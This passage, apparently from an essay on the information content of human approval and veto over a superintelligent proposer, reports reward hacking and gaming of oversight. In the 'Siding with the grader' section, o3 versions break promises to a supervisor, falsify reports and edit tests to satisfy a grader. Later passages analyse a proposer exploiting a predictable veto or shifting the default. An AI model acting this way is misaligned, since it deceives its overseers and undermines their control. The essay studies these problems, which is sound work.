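If the proposer keeps drawing plans until the human accepts one, the probability of the vetoed plans goes to the plans in the acceptance set instead of the default. Beirami and colleagues call this procedure rewind-and-repeat, and show that it moves the distribution of plans by exactly log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the approval rate. A single yes provides the same selection bits, but the human now gets them every time, so the town always ends up with a northern bridge.

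The human has to judge an average of 1/p plans to find an acceptable one, which is four for the town. Getting 10 selection bits takes an average of 1,024 plans, or about six weeks at one plan an hour, day and night. Getting 20 takes 1,048,576 plans, or about 120 years, and getting 30 takes more than 120,000 years. If exactly one of 2²⁰ possible plans were acceptable, a proposer that never repeated a refused plan would cut the average from 120 years to 60.

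Refusing plans one at a time gains the human very little until the proposer finds the right plan. Suppose the human wants one of 2²⁰ equally likely plans and refuses the first 20. That leaves 1,048,556 candidates and reduces the proposer's uncertainty from 20 bits to 19.99997. Unless the refusals also change the proposer, as they would in training, its next plan is hardly more likely to succeed than its first.

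A refusal gives the proposer more information when the refused plan represents many others. If the steel arch at the northern site represents all four northern bridges, refusing it rules out all four. Comparisons can help too, because a human who would refuse two plans can still tell the proposer which is closer to being acceptable. That answer can carry a full bit of information where two refusals would carry almost none. It is useful only if knowing which plan is closer helps the proposer find an acceptable one, as it might when designing a bridge but would not when guessing a password.

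The human usually won't know the approval rate, but the length of the search gives an estimate of how selective it was. If the first yes comes at proposal number M, Beirami and colleagues show that the sum

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1)

equals the number of selection bits on average, once converted from nats. A yes to the fifth plan gives a sum of 2.08 nats, or 3.0 bits. A single search is only a rough guide, since luck has a large effect on how long it lasts.

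For the same average amount of reading, a search selects more strongly than a menu. A searcher who approves one plan in 16 reads 16 plans on average and gets 4 bits of selection, and the chosen plan beats a random one 97% of the time. Picking the best from a menu of 16 gives at most 2.65 bits and beats a random plan at most 94% of the time. But the searcher has to know in advance what a plan in the top sixteenth looks like, while someone with a menu only has to pick a favourite. A search can also take much longer than average, and about one in 22 would go past 48 plans.

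More rounds cannot make up for mistaken approvals. If one plan in 2²⁰ is good and the human wrongly accepts one bad plan in 1,000, the first yes will come after about 1,000 proposals, and the approved plan will be bad about 999 times in 1,000. A yes from this human multiplies the odds that a plan is good by at most 1,000, which is about 10 bits. A second check with the same error rate could add another 10 bits if its mistakes were independent, but it would add none if it wrongly accepted the same plans.

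### Twenty questions

The parlour game Twenty Questions shows how much more the same number of answers can achieve. One player thinks of an object, and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Gill and Wu (2010) explain in *Twenty Questions Games Always End With Yes* that the game gets its name because 20 answers of one bit each can distinguish 2²⁰ objects, about a million. The questioner starts with a broad question, such as whether the object is an animal, and each answer removes about half of the remaining possibilities.

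A proposer can ask about plans in the same way, as in the earlier case of eight possible wishes. If a search stops at the first yes, it continues only after a no, so each round adds one possible outcome. If each question instead halves the candidates, the search continues after either answer, so each round doubles the number of possible outcomes. For 2²⁰ equally likely candidates, halving takes 20 questions, while proposing them one at a time takes more than 500,000 proposals on average.

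Some wishes may be more likely than others. Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2016), in *Twenty (simple) questions*, start from a basic result of information theory. A questioner who must identify one of several possibilities with certainty needs, on average, at least as many questions as the entropy H, and the best strategy needs fewer than H + 1. That strategy follows a Huffman code, which gives likelier possibilities shorter sequences of answers. The proposer that has read the town council's minutes gives the northern site a probability of 0.9. It should ask about that site first, and it will need 1.17 questions on average, between the entropy of 0.63 and the upper limit of 1.63.

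A Huffman strategy can end with a no. Once the human has ruled out three sites, the proposer knows that the answer is the fourth, but the human has not approved anything. Gill and Wu point out that the parlour game instead ends when the questioner names the object and the other player says yes. Steering by approval needs the same ending if the human is to keep a veto over the finished plan. Gill and Wu prove that with this ending the average number of questions still lies between H and H + 1, and that adding a confirmation where one is missing raises the average by at most half a question. For 2²⁰ equally likely plans, the average is 20.5.

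With only four candidates and a compulsory final yes, halving has no advantage, as Gill and Wu note. Naming the candidates one by one, most likely first, takes fewer questions on average than splitting them into pairs, unless all four are equally likely, in which case the methods tie. In the town, both methods take an average of 2.5 questions if all four sites are equally likely. For the proposer that has read the minutes, naming the sites one by one takes an average of 1.2 questions and splitting them into pairs takes 2.07. Ordinary proposals therefore work well when there are few candidates or one clear favourite, but are impractical when there are a million candidates and none stands out.

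### When some answers are wrong

Halving requires every answer to be right, because after one mistake the proposer keeps searching in the wrong half. If the human gets each answer wrong 10% of the time, 20 answers will all be right only 12% of the time.

Each answer from this human carries 1 − h(0.1), or 0.53 bits. Thirty-seven answers carry at most 19.65 bits, so singling out one of 2²⁰ plans with near certainty takes at least 38. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) contains a general version of this limit for finding an item in a long ordered list. The average number of questions can't be much less than

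(1 − δ) × log₂ N / (1 − h(ε))

where N is the number of items, ε is the error rate and δ is the chance of failure that the searcher will tolerate. A searcher willing to fail one time in ten can save at most about a tenth of the questions.

The simplest remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. With seven repeats, the majority is wrong 0.27% of the time, and all 20 majority answers are right about 95% of the time. That takes 140 answers, far more than 38. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives a general formula for how many repeats are enough. The formula is more conservative, requiring about 760 answers in total for the same 95%.

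A better method keeps track of how likely each candidate is, and always asks the question that splits the current probability in half. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) traces this idea to Horstein, who devised it for sending a number over an unreliable line, and reports a proof by Jedynak and colleagues that no other method leaves less uncertainty. With a 10% error rate, each answer multiplies the probability of the candidates it favours by 1.8 and that of the others by 0.2. A right answer therefore moves the true wish up by 0.85 bits, and a wrong one moves it down by 2.32. The average is

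0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits

which is exactly the information in an answer. A mistake sets the search back by the equivalent of about three right answers, but does not ruin it.

All these results assume that errors are independent, so that a human who was wrong once will probably be right the next time. That assumption fits slips of attention, but not a human who misunderstands a plan and will give the same wrong answer every time the proposer asks. Repeating the question can't correct such a mistake, and because the answers agree, the wrong answer will look certain.

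### Menus that refine a plan

Menus let the human choose among far more plans when each menu builds on the last. The proposer might first offer eight broad approaches, then eight versions of the approach the human picked, then eight variations on the chosen version. Twenty such menus lead to 8²⁰, or 2⁶⁰, possible plans, and the human reads only 160 descriptions. A single menu with the same range would have about a billion billion entries.

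Some language models write in a similar way, drafting several versions of the next few words, keeping the best and continuing from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that the limit on the KL divergence grows in proportion to the number of choices, because each choice among n options can add at most log n − (n − 1)/n. If the proposer fills 20 menus of eight at random, the limit is about 35 bits. This is less than 60 because, as before, the best of eight random options need not come from the top eighth. Picking the best of 160 complete plans would use the same number of descriptions but give at most 5.9 bits.

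But the human has to choose among unfinished plans. To get a good result, they should score each beginning by how well the plan is likely to turn out, an argument that Beirami and colleagues attribute to earlier work on this kind of text generation. A human who picks the northern site in the first menu may find in the fifth that the ground there will support only an ugly bridge. To choose well at the start, they would have to predict how the superintelligence will continue the plan, which is much harder than judging a finished one.

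Longer menus reduce the number of rounds but not the amount of reading. One menu of eight gives 3 bits and requires reading eight descriptions, while three menus of two give 3 bits with six descriptions. Getting 60 bits would take 20 menus of eight, with 160 descriptions, or 60 menus of two, with 120. Long menus make sense when each round is slow, for instance because the proposer needs a week to prepare the next menu.

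Menu options can also be groups of plans. *Quantum Search in an Ordered List via Adaptive Learning* includes a search that divides an ordered list into several parts of nearly equal probability and tests which part contains the target, with some chance of a wrong answer. Suppose a human chooses among eight groups and errs 10% of the time, with each wrong group equally likely. Each answer carries 2.25 bits, so nine answers can carry the 20 bits that would take 38 yes-or-no answers at the same error rate.

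### Twenty judgments compared

The table compares ways of using 20 human judgments, assuming the human never errs. Each of the 20 plans in the single menu counts as one judgment.

| Method | Possible outcomes | Most the answers can convey (bits) | What the human has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plan at a time, stopping at the first yes | 21 | 4.4 | Up to 20 complete plans |
| One menu of 20 plans, or none of them | 21 | 4.4 | 20 complete plans |
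| 20 questions that each halve the candidates | 2²⁰ | 20 | 20 groups of plans, the first with 524,288 members |
| 20 menus of 8, each refining the last choice | 2⁶⁰ | 60 | 160 plans, most of them unfinished |

Halving questions save time only if the plans in a group have something in common that the human can judge without reading them, such as a location or a price. Otherwise, the human has to read half a million plans to say whether the one they want is among them. At one plan an hour, that would take 60 years, as long as going through the candidates one by one.

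The best possible questions may be complicated, because a Huffman strategy can call for a question about any set of candidates, as Dagan and colleagues note. To describe an arbitrary set of 2²⁰ plans, the proposer has to mark each plan as in or out, which takes about a million bits, or 44 pages of 3,000 characters. The human would have to read and understand those pages to give a one-bit answer. Dagan and colleagues show that, for N candidates, a fixed set of about 1.25ᴺ questions is always enough for an optimal strategy. That would shorten each question to about 14 pages, which is hardly more practical. Filmus and Mehalel (2021), in *Optimal sets of questions for Twenty Questions*, extended the result to questions with more than two answers. By their formula, a question with eight possible answers would take about 32 pages.

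Giving up a little efficiency makes the questions far simpler. If the candidates have a natural order, such as by price, Dagan and colleagues prove that two kinds of question are enough to stay within H + 1 questions on average: whether the wanted plan comes before a certain point in the order, and whether it is a particular plan. With 2²⁰ candidates, the proposer can state either kind in 21 bits. Their method asks about a particular plan whenever that plan has a probability above 0.3, and otherwise asks the order question that splits the probability most evenly. If plans differ in several ordered features, such as price, height and completion date, asking about one feature at a time adds at most one question per feature.

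Questions like these are easy to understand, but they work only if the features capture what the human cares about. Two bridges can have the same price, height and completion date even though only one of them will stand. The human also has to know what they want before they see it, and a person may recognize a good bridge without being able to say beforehand what it should cost or how tall it should be. Answering 20 questions about price and height is already part of the work of writing the plan, which approval was meant to spare the human.

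## Training a system on many verdicts

When a human refuses one plan out of a million, the proposer learns almost nothing about which plan to try next. Training on each verdict is more useful because it slightly changes the system that writes the plans, and so changes the probability of every plan the system might write afterwards.

Reinforcement learning trains a system on many verdicts. The system makes an attempt, a judge scores it, and a training program adjusts the system's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. The judge may be a person or a program that checks answers. Policy gradient methods, a common family, make the steps of a successful attempt more likely and those of a failed attempt less likely. The size of the adjustment depends on the advantage, which is the attempt's score minus the average score.

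Suppose the town's proposer makes 1,600 proposals, about 100 for each of the sixteen bridges, and the human accepts only the northern ones. Each yes to a northern steel arch makes the proposer more likely to offer steel arches as well as northern sites. But northern plans always get a yes, while steel arches get one a quarter of the time, the same as every other design. Over many verdicts, the effects favouring the northern site add up, while the effects for and against steel arches cancel. The proposer ends up offering northern bridges nearly every time, which a veto over a single plan could not achieve.

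### At most one bit per attempt

In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), the AI researcher John Schulman showed why this kind of training takes in information slowly. After each attempt, the adjustment to the parameters is a product:

G = S × A

Here S is the direction that would make the attempt more likely, and A is the advantage. The training program can work out S from the attempt and the current parameters, without any judge. Only A depends on the judge's standard, R. Given everything that happened in earlier rounds, the adjustment therefore can't reveal more about the standard than A does:

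I(G; R) ≤ H(A)

With a yes-or-no score, A has two possible values, so H(A) is at most one bit, no matter how long the attempt was or how many parameters the adjustment changes.

The bits add up over many attempts. In one of Schulman's experiments, a language model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, which allows at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million attempts, for at most 5.3 million bits. Even the smaller figure is more than five times the 60,000 bits in a 10,000-word plan, so the comparison between one bit and a whole plan no longer applies. But programs judged these attempts using an answer key. A human judging one plan an hour, day and night, would need more than 36 years to give 320,000 verdicts.

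Schulman also tested a prediction of the argument, that if training takes in so little information, a small number of adjustable parameters should be enough to hold it. The experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest standard add-on has about 3 million, and training it worked as well as training the full model. This is evidence that the training needs little storage, though it doesn't measure how many bits the model absorbed. Schulman adds that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy gradient methods. A system that also learned to predict its observations could gain much more from each attempt, because the observations provide information beyond the verdict.

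### Rare successes and long attempts

A verdict carries a full bit only when yes and no are equally likely. The table compares the average information in a verdict with the information the system would gain from seeing the right answer, assuming there is only one right answer and the system would have produced it with the probability in the first column.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average information in a verdict (bits) | Information in the right answer (bits) |
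|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |

The last row describes an untrained system guessing the next word from a vocabulary of 100,000. Seeing the word would give it about 92,000 times as much information as being told whether its guess was right. If each tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing, this system needs four times that amount before a verdict provides about half a bit. A system that never succeeds learns nothing, because it gets the same verdict every time.

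Developers avoid most of this climb by first pretraining a model to predict the next token (a short chunk of text, often a whole word) in a vast amount of text. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares pretraining with reinforcement learning. In pretraining, each token provides up to 16 bits at first and about 3 bits once the model predicts text well. In reinforcement learning, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a verdict, so it takes in less than 0.0001 bits per token. An attempt at a task that takes a skilled person an hour or more might run to a million tokens, by the essay's guess, which would leave less than a millionth of a bit per token.

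These are upper limits, as the essay points out, and a model may learn less from either kind of training. A score for partial success could also provide more than one bit. The bits differ in value too, because much of what pretraining teaches is the exact wording of text that nobody needs to reproduce.

Longer attempts also yield fewer human verdicts. A system that ran month-long projects one after another would get at most 12 bits a year. Running a thousand projects at once would raise the limit to 12,000 bits, but only if people could judge a thousand projects a month.

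### Learning to reason with 13 numbers

Such small amounts of information can still change behaviour greatly. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school mathematics problems. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained only 13 new numbers, which set the strength of fixed random patterns of change throughout the network. A program marked each final answer right or wrong.

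Reinforcement learning on 13 parameters raised the model's success rate on test problems from 76% to 91%. Training a single parameter raised it by about 4 points, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Morris and colleagues also tried supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token. The success rate then reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

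Each of the 13 numbers takes up 16 bits, so together they hold 208 bits, enough to store 26 characters of text. The model made four attempts at every problem in each of three passes, so it received about 90,000 verdicts, and everything it learned from them had to fit into those 208 bits.

The gain depends on the set-up. In a second experiment, with harder training problems and a different testing procedure, the same model started at 88.2% on GSM8K and reached 91.8% with 13 trainable numbers. Part of the rise from 76% may therefore come from adapting to the format of the test. The second experiment still shows a large effect on harder material, with the average score over six mathematics tests rising from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from training every parameter. The results cover only mathematics, and Morris and colleagues note that similar problems may have appeared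 in the Qwen models' pretraining data. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trainable numbers.

A verdict can teach a model more than a worked solution, even though it contains fewer bits. A worked solution contains hundreds of bits, but most of them concern its wording. Supervised training pushes the model to reproduce all of them, so a model with room for only 208 new bits has little left for the mathematics. A verdict concerns only whether the answer was right. Morris and colleagues propose that features which matter to the score build up over repeated attempts while the rest cancel out. This is a hypothesis, but it fits their comparison.

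### Selecting among existing abilities

Verdicts that provide few bits can make only changes that take few bits to specify. Nobody could teach a model English from scratch with 208 bits. Morris and colleagues mention the theory that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training changes only its style, for instance by making its solutions longer. On this view, feedback selects among abilities the model acquired in pretraining. Selecting one of a thousand such abilities takes about 10 bits, however sophisticated each one is.

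The experiments give this view some support. Larger models, which have presumably learned more in pretraining, needed fewer trainable numbers to come close to their best performance. The method also means that a system can't get a yes for something it never does.

An older experiment shows that the view is not true of all training on feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The robot had no pretraining, and it was unclear how anyone could have written a formula that rewarded a backflip. A person instead watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat after about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. (The researchers gave this feedback themselves.)

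Those comparisons did not score the robot's attempts directly. They trained a second program to give each moment of behaviour a score, so that the predicted chance of preferring clip 1 was

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the total scores of the two clips. The robot then practised against this program, and people saw less than 1% of what it did. The program could score any number of attempts, but its scores could contain no more information about the person's wishes than the comparisons and the designers' own assumptions had put there. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. At that rate, a choice between two clips carries at most 0.71 bits, and 900 choices carry at most about 640.

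A backflip requires far more than 640 bits of detail about when and how hard to push each joint. The robot got the rest from the simulator, by seeing what each movement led to, just as Ashby's thermostat got most of its information from the water. So verdicts can lead to new abilities when the system has another way to learn how to win approval, and the human's verdicts then determine what it practises. The essay on inefficiency gives the related example of DeepMind's Go-playing system, which became far better than any human at Go through reinforcement learning but could not play tic-tac-toe against a child.

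The number of answers needed to teach a task also depends on the program that learns from them. *Preference Transformer* (2023), which describes a later version of the method, reports teaching a double backflip with 300 human answers. A program that scored each moment separately failed at the same task because it could not count the rotations.

### Overfitting to the judge

Verdicts are evidence of both what the human wants and what the human will accept. These differ when the judge makes mistakes, and training then favors what the human will accept. Christiano and colleagues saw a simple case when they trained the scoring program only on comparisons from early in the process. In the video game Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. The early comparisons included no play like this, so the program had not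 learned to score it low. Collecting new comparisons as the player changed prevented the problem.

Statisticians face a similar difficulty when they test many ideas on the same data and keep the one that looks best. Some of that idea's success will be luck, which is called overfitting. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves a limit on overfitting that depends only on the number of answers obtained from the data. The theorem is about data sets, but by analogy the judge can take the place of the data.

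Suppose the judge has random quirks, and that any system chosen without consulting the judge has a probability of at most β of benefiting from them. After k yes-or-no answers there are only 2ᵏ possible sets of answers, so training can end in at most 2ᵏ different systems. Adding up the risk for each gives

probability of overfitting ≤ 2ᵏ β

The factor of 2ᵏ also appears in the guessing bound, but here it limits how much k answers can raise the chance of exploiting the judge's quirks. If β is one in a million, the risk after ten answers is at most about one in 1,000. After twenty, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the risk.

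The limit lasts much longer when the score is an average over many independent cases, because luck then rarely makes much difference. For n cases, a standard inequality shows that the chance of a given system's average exceeding its true rate by more than τ is at most e^(−2nτ²). The 13 trained numbers in the Qwen experiment could have at most 2²⁰⁸ combinations of values, which left little room to memorize accidents in the judge's verdicts. When the inequality is applied to all these combinations at once, with 7,500 problems, the chance that the model did more than ten percentage points better on them than it would on new problems of the same kind is below 1%, despite the 90,000 verdicts. This assumes that the problems were a random sample and that the original model had not already seen them.

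The theorem's bound depends on the number of possible answers, and limiting only the average information in bits gives much weaker protection. By Dwork and colleagues' formula, with β at one in a million, a source providing 10 bits on average could allow a risk as high as 25%. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) uses mutual information to limit the average size of the error, not the chance of a rare disaster. It measures how much the final choice depends on noise in the data, separately from the useful information an analyst is trying to extract.

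Answers also reveal less information when most of them are predictable. Suppose developers keep a second judge out of training, consult that judge up to 1,000 times, and stop after ten unexpected answers. The judge's answers can then form about 2⁷⁸ possible records instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Dwork and colleagues use this idea to let analysts check their work against the same reserved data many times.

This analysis applies only to accidental quirks. If people generally overlook weak foundations in a beautifully illustrated plan, β is not small, and a second judge will probably make the same mistake. A system that learns to illustrate its plans beautifully has then correctly learned how the judges behave, and more verdicts from them will only reinforce what it learned.

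### Siding with the grader

Suppose one proposer aims to do what the human wants, and another aims only to get a yes. On plans that the human always judges correctly, both have reason to propose the same things, so they receive the same verdicts and the same adjustments. Even millions of such verdicts carry zero bits about which of the two the human is training. When the human judges wrongly, the proposers behave differently, and the one that aims for a yes gets the better score.

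Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured how strongly a real system tended to please its grader, the automatic program that scores it in training. They studied four versions of OpenAI's model o3, saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, to change what the model believed the grader wanted. Telling the model directly might have failed, because a capable model can recognize such a statement as a test.

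In one experiment, the documents for one copy described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. The documents for the other copy swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and faced a coding task it could finish only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
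|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader whether that meant keeping its promise or breaking it, against what it believed its developers wanted. If the two sets of documents were equally likely, an observer who saw which it did would learn 0.50 bits about what it thought the grader rewarded, compared with 0.02 bits for the early version. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

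Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model gave the grader more weight during training relative to users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, their relative weight changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority.

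The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the trend was weak or uncertain on some of those tasks. The grader was also a program, so the experiment does not show how strongly a system would learn to please human judges. Højmark and colleagues did find a similar effect in two other models, which Redwood Research had trained on programming problems. That grader accepted any code that passed its tests, and both models had learned to pass by editing the tests. In one model, the difference in behaviour between when it believed the grader preferred one coding style and when it believed the grader preferred the opposite rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the other, it rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned from the mistaken approvals to pay attention to the grader's preferences in general,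 as well as to cheat by editing tests.

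## When the proposer can predict the verdict

Suppose the town's proposer knows the human so well that it can predict their answer to any bridge proposal. The human wants the bridge at the northern site, and the proposer would rather build at the southern one. It proposes a northern bridge, and the human says yes. The answer carries no information, because it was certain in advance. But the human's power to veto still changed the outcome, since without it the town would have had a southern bridge.

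The veto was also valuable without carrying information in the earlier case of a plan that everyone knew to be worth −1,000, but there the human had to refuse the plan. Here the proposer never offers the plan that the human would have refused. The same bridge would be built even if the human were absent, as long as the proposer believed they were still there to answer.

### What a predictable veto does

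Without a veto, the proposer carries out its favourite plan in the whole plan space. With a veto, it knows that any plan outside the acceptance set leads to the default, so it picks its favourite plan inside the set if it prefers that plan to the default.

The constraint comes from the answers the human would give to all the plans, including those the proposer never shows. One answer carries at most one bit, but the acceptance set determines the answer for every plan, so an arbitrary set takes one bit per plan to describe, or 16 bits for the town. With 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ plans, nobody's standards could be that arbitrary, because no brain could hold so much information. But even a standard that fits on one page of 3,000 characters contains about 3,000 bits, by Shannon's estimate for English.

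Some of that information shows up in what gets built. When the proposer didn't know the human's wish, an observer who saw only what got built learned an average of 0.5 bits about the wish. If the proposer knows the wish and needs a yes, the bridge always goes up at the wanted site, and the observer learns all 2 bits. The proposer still chooses the design to suit its own taste. In the harder case of 2⁴⁰ sets of wishes, each satisfied by only one plan, a proposer that knew the human's wishes would have to carry out the matching plan to get a yes, so the wishes would determine all 40 bits.

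The extra bits come from what the proposer already knew, not from the verdict. But the proposer would not have built at the northern site on the basis of that knowledge alone; the veto gave it a reason to apply it. The one-bit argument treats a limit on how much the verdict tells the proposer as a limit on how much the veto can influence its choices. The argument is weakest for a superintelligence, which would presumably predict people very well.

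The acceptance set depends on the answers the human actually gives. If the proposer foresees that the human will be too tired on Friday to object to a southern bridge, then southern bridges are in the set that day, whatever the human thinks of them on Monday.

An unbroken record of approvals can't show whether the veto constrains anything. The idealized Steve also approved every proposal, but his acceptance set contained every plan, so the proposer was free to do anything. The town's acceptance set contains only four of the sixteen bridges. Steve and the town differ only in how they would answer plans that nobody proposes, so telling them apart would require showing them plans they should refuse.

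### The agenda setter's offer

A proposer that must stay inside the acceptance set can still choose any plan in it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied how much a proposer gains from this freedom in local government. An official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a level that the law sets in advance. Romer and Rosenthal called the official the agenda setter and assumed this person knows the voters' preferences and wants the largest budget that will pass.

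In a version with one human, each plan is a point on a line. The default is 0, the human's ideal is 1, the proposer's ideal is 5, and each side's loss is the distance between its ideal and the outcome. A refusal keeps the default and gives the human a loss of 1, so the human accepts anything from 0 to 2. The proposer offers 2. The human's loss is still 1, but the human says yes because Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter does. The proposer's loss falls from 5 to 3, so the proposer gets the whole benefit of the agreement.

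Without the veto, the proposer would choose 5 and the human would lose 4, so the veto helps the human a good deal. But it leaves the human no better off than the default, which the number of bits doesn't reflect. If plans are spread evenly from −3 to 5, the acceptance set covers a quarter of them, so an acceptance provides 2 selection bits. By the human's ranking, the offer of 2 also has an optimization power of 2 bits, the lowest score an accepted plan can have. A plan within 0.01 of the human's ideal would score at least 8.6 bits, but the human would have given the same yes.

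The outcome depends heavily on the default, as the table shows for the same two ideals.

| Default | What the human accepts | What the proposer offers | Human's loss under the default | Human's loss under the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 to 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 to 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| −3 | −3 to 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| −5 | −5 to 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

A worse default makes the human willing to accept more, and the proposer asks for more until it reaches its own ideal. The human gains from the agreement only in the last row, because there the proposer's ideal is less than the most the human would accept. Romer and Rosenthal prove in general that a worse default never leads to a smaller approved budget, as long as the setter can still find a proposal that passes. In the earlier example of an epidemic where the default is no treatment, the human would accept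 almost any treatment, including one that mostly served the proposer's purposes.

They also conclude that most voters may be better off if the official can raise some taxes without asking them, a result they call seemingly perverse. If every tax needs approval, a refusal means no spending at all, and the official can use that threat to pass a very large budget. The first two rows of the table show the same effect. If the proposer could go as far as 0.9 without permission, the default would be 0.9 instead of 0, and the human's loss would fall from 1 to 0.1. So requiring approval for everything can leave the human worse off than requiring it only for plans that go beyond a reasonable minimum.

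In this model, the proposer cannot change the default. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of Oregon, where school boards could spend up to a legal limit without a vote. The limit depended on the district's spending in 1916, with 6% added for each year since, so no current official could affect it. A superintelligence might have more influence over what happens after a refusal. If it could lower the default from 0 to −3, the human would approve the superintelligence's ideal outcome while still being free to veto it.

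The human could do better if they could bind themselves in advance to refuse everything except 1, even offers that would be better for them than refusing. The proposer would then offer 1, because it prefers 1 to 0, and the human would get exactly what they wanted with a single yes. But a human who is offered 1.5 loses 0.5 by accepting and 1 by refusing, so unless something binds them, the proposer will predict that they will accept.

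### When the proposer is unsure what the human wants

So far, the proposer's knowledge of the human's wishes has mostly helped the human, because it makes the proposer more likely to do what the human wants. But a proposer with other aims can use this knowledge to offer the human as little as they will accept. *From Design to Disclosure (2024)* shows this in a study of what a person with a veto should reveal before bargaining. If the default is 0 and the proposer always wants more, a proposer that knows the human's ideal offers twice that ideal, which is worth no more to the human than the default. No other belief the proposer could hold would leave the human worse off.

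*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) works out what a proposer should do if it is unsure of the human's ideal and can offer a menu. Suppose the human's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 5, the default is still 0, and the proposer's ideal is still 5. If the proposer can make only one offer, it should offer 5. The human accepts only if their ideal is at least 2.5, so the average outcome is 2.5. If the proposer instead offers every point from 0 to 5, the human picks their ideal, and the average outcome is again 2.5.

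The proposer does equally well on average with either method, but the human's average loss is 1.25 with the single offer and zero with the menu, which always gives them their ideal outcome. The human's average loss would also be 1.25 if the proposer knew the ideal and made the best offer for itself. A proposer that dislikes risk even slightly will prefer the menu, because the single offer leads to 0 half the time and 5 half the time, while the menu gives outcomes spread over the whole range.

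Kartik and colleagues prove that the full menu is the proposer's best method whenever higher ideals are no more common than lower ones, even if the proposer could also offer lotteries. For example, if the proposer removed the options between 2 and 3, humans with ideals just above 2 would choose 2, which is worse for the proposer, and those with ideals just below 3 would choose 3, which is better. If lower ideals are more common, the proposer loses more than it gains.

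If higher ideals are more common, the proposer may prefer to remove options. In the extreme case, it offers only its own ideal and accepts that some humans will refuse. In less extreme cases, it may offer everything above some minimum. The proposer allows less choice as the human becomes more likely to share its preferences, because a refusal is then less likely.

These results assume that the human understands every option on the menu and that the proposer sticks to the menu it announced. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022) studied a proposer that makes one offer at a time and cannot commit to future offers. The human may then refuse an acceptable offer in the hope of getting a better one. In some equilibria (where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour), the proposer starts with demanding offers but gives way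 quickly, and a patient human gets close to their ideal outcome unless that ideal is extreme.

But the proposer can also learn from a refusal and use what it learns against the human. Suppose the human's ideal is either 2, in which case the most they would accept is 4, or 3.5. If the proposer opens with 5, a human whose ideal is 3.5 has reason to refuse, because the proposer would then think the ideal was probably 2 and come down to 4, which this human prefers to 5. If its offers only come down, the proposer can therefore expect no more than about 4 from a patient human.

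The proposer can do better by starting low, a method that Ali, Kartik and Kleiner call leapfrogging. It first offers slightly less than 2. A human whose ideal is 2 accepts. A human whose ideal is 3.5 refuses and waits for 5, which is slightly closer to 3.5 than the first offer is. The refusal shows that the human's ideal is 3.5, so the proposer can hold out for 5. If the ideal is 3.5 with probability 0.8, the average outcome is about 4.4 instead of 4. The human with the higher ideal has a loss of 1.5 instead of 0.5, while the human with the lower ideal has a loss of nearly zero instead of 2.

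Ali, Kartik and Kleiner prove that, when both sides are patient, there is an equilibrium in which the proposer does about this well. In a more general version with many possible ideals, the proposer can do about as well as if it could commit to a strategy from the start. Equilibria that are better for the human can exist in the same situation, and the mathematics does not determine which one will occur. They suggest that it depends on norms, meaning what each side has come to expect of the other. More rounds let the human convey more information, as the earlier count of possible outcomes showed, but the human doesn't necessarily benefit from conveying it.

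### Random plans and chosen plans

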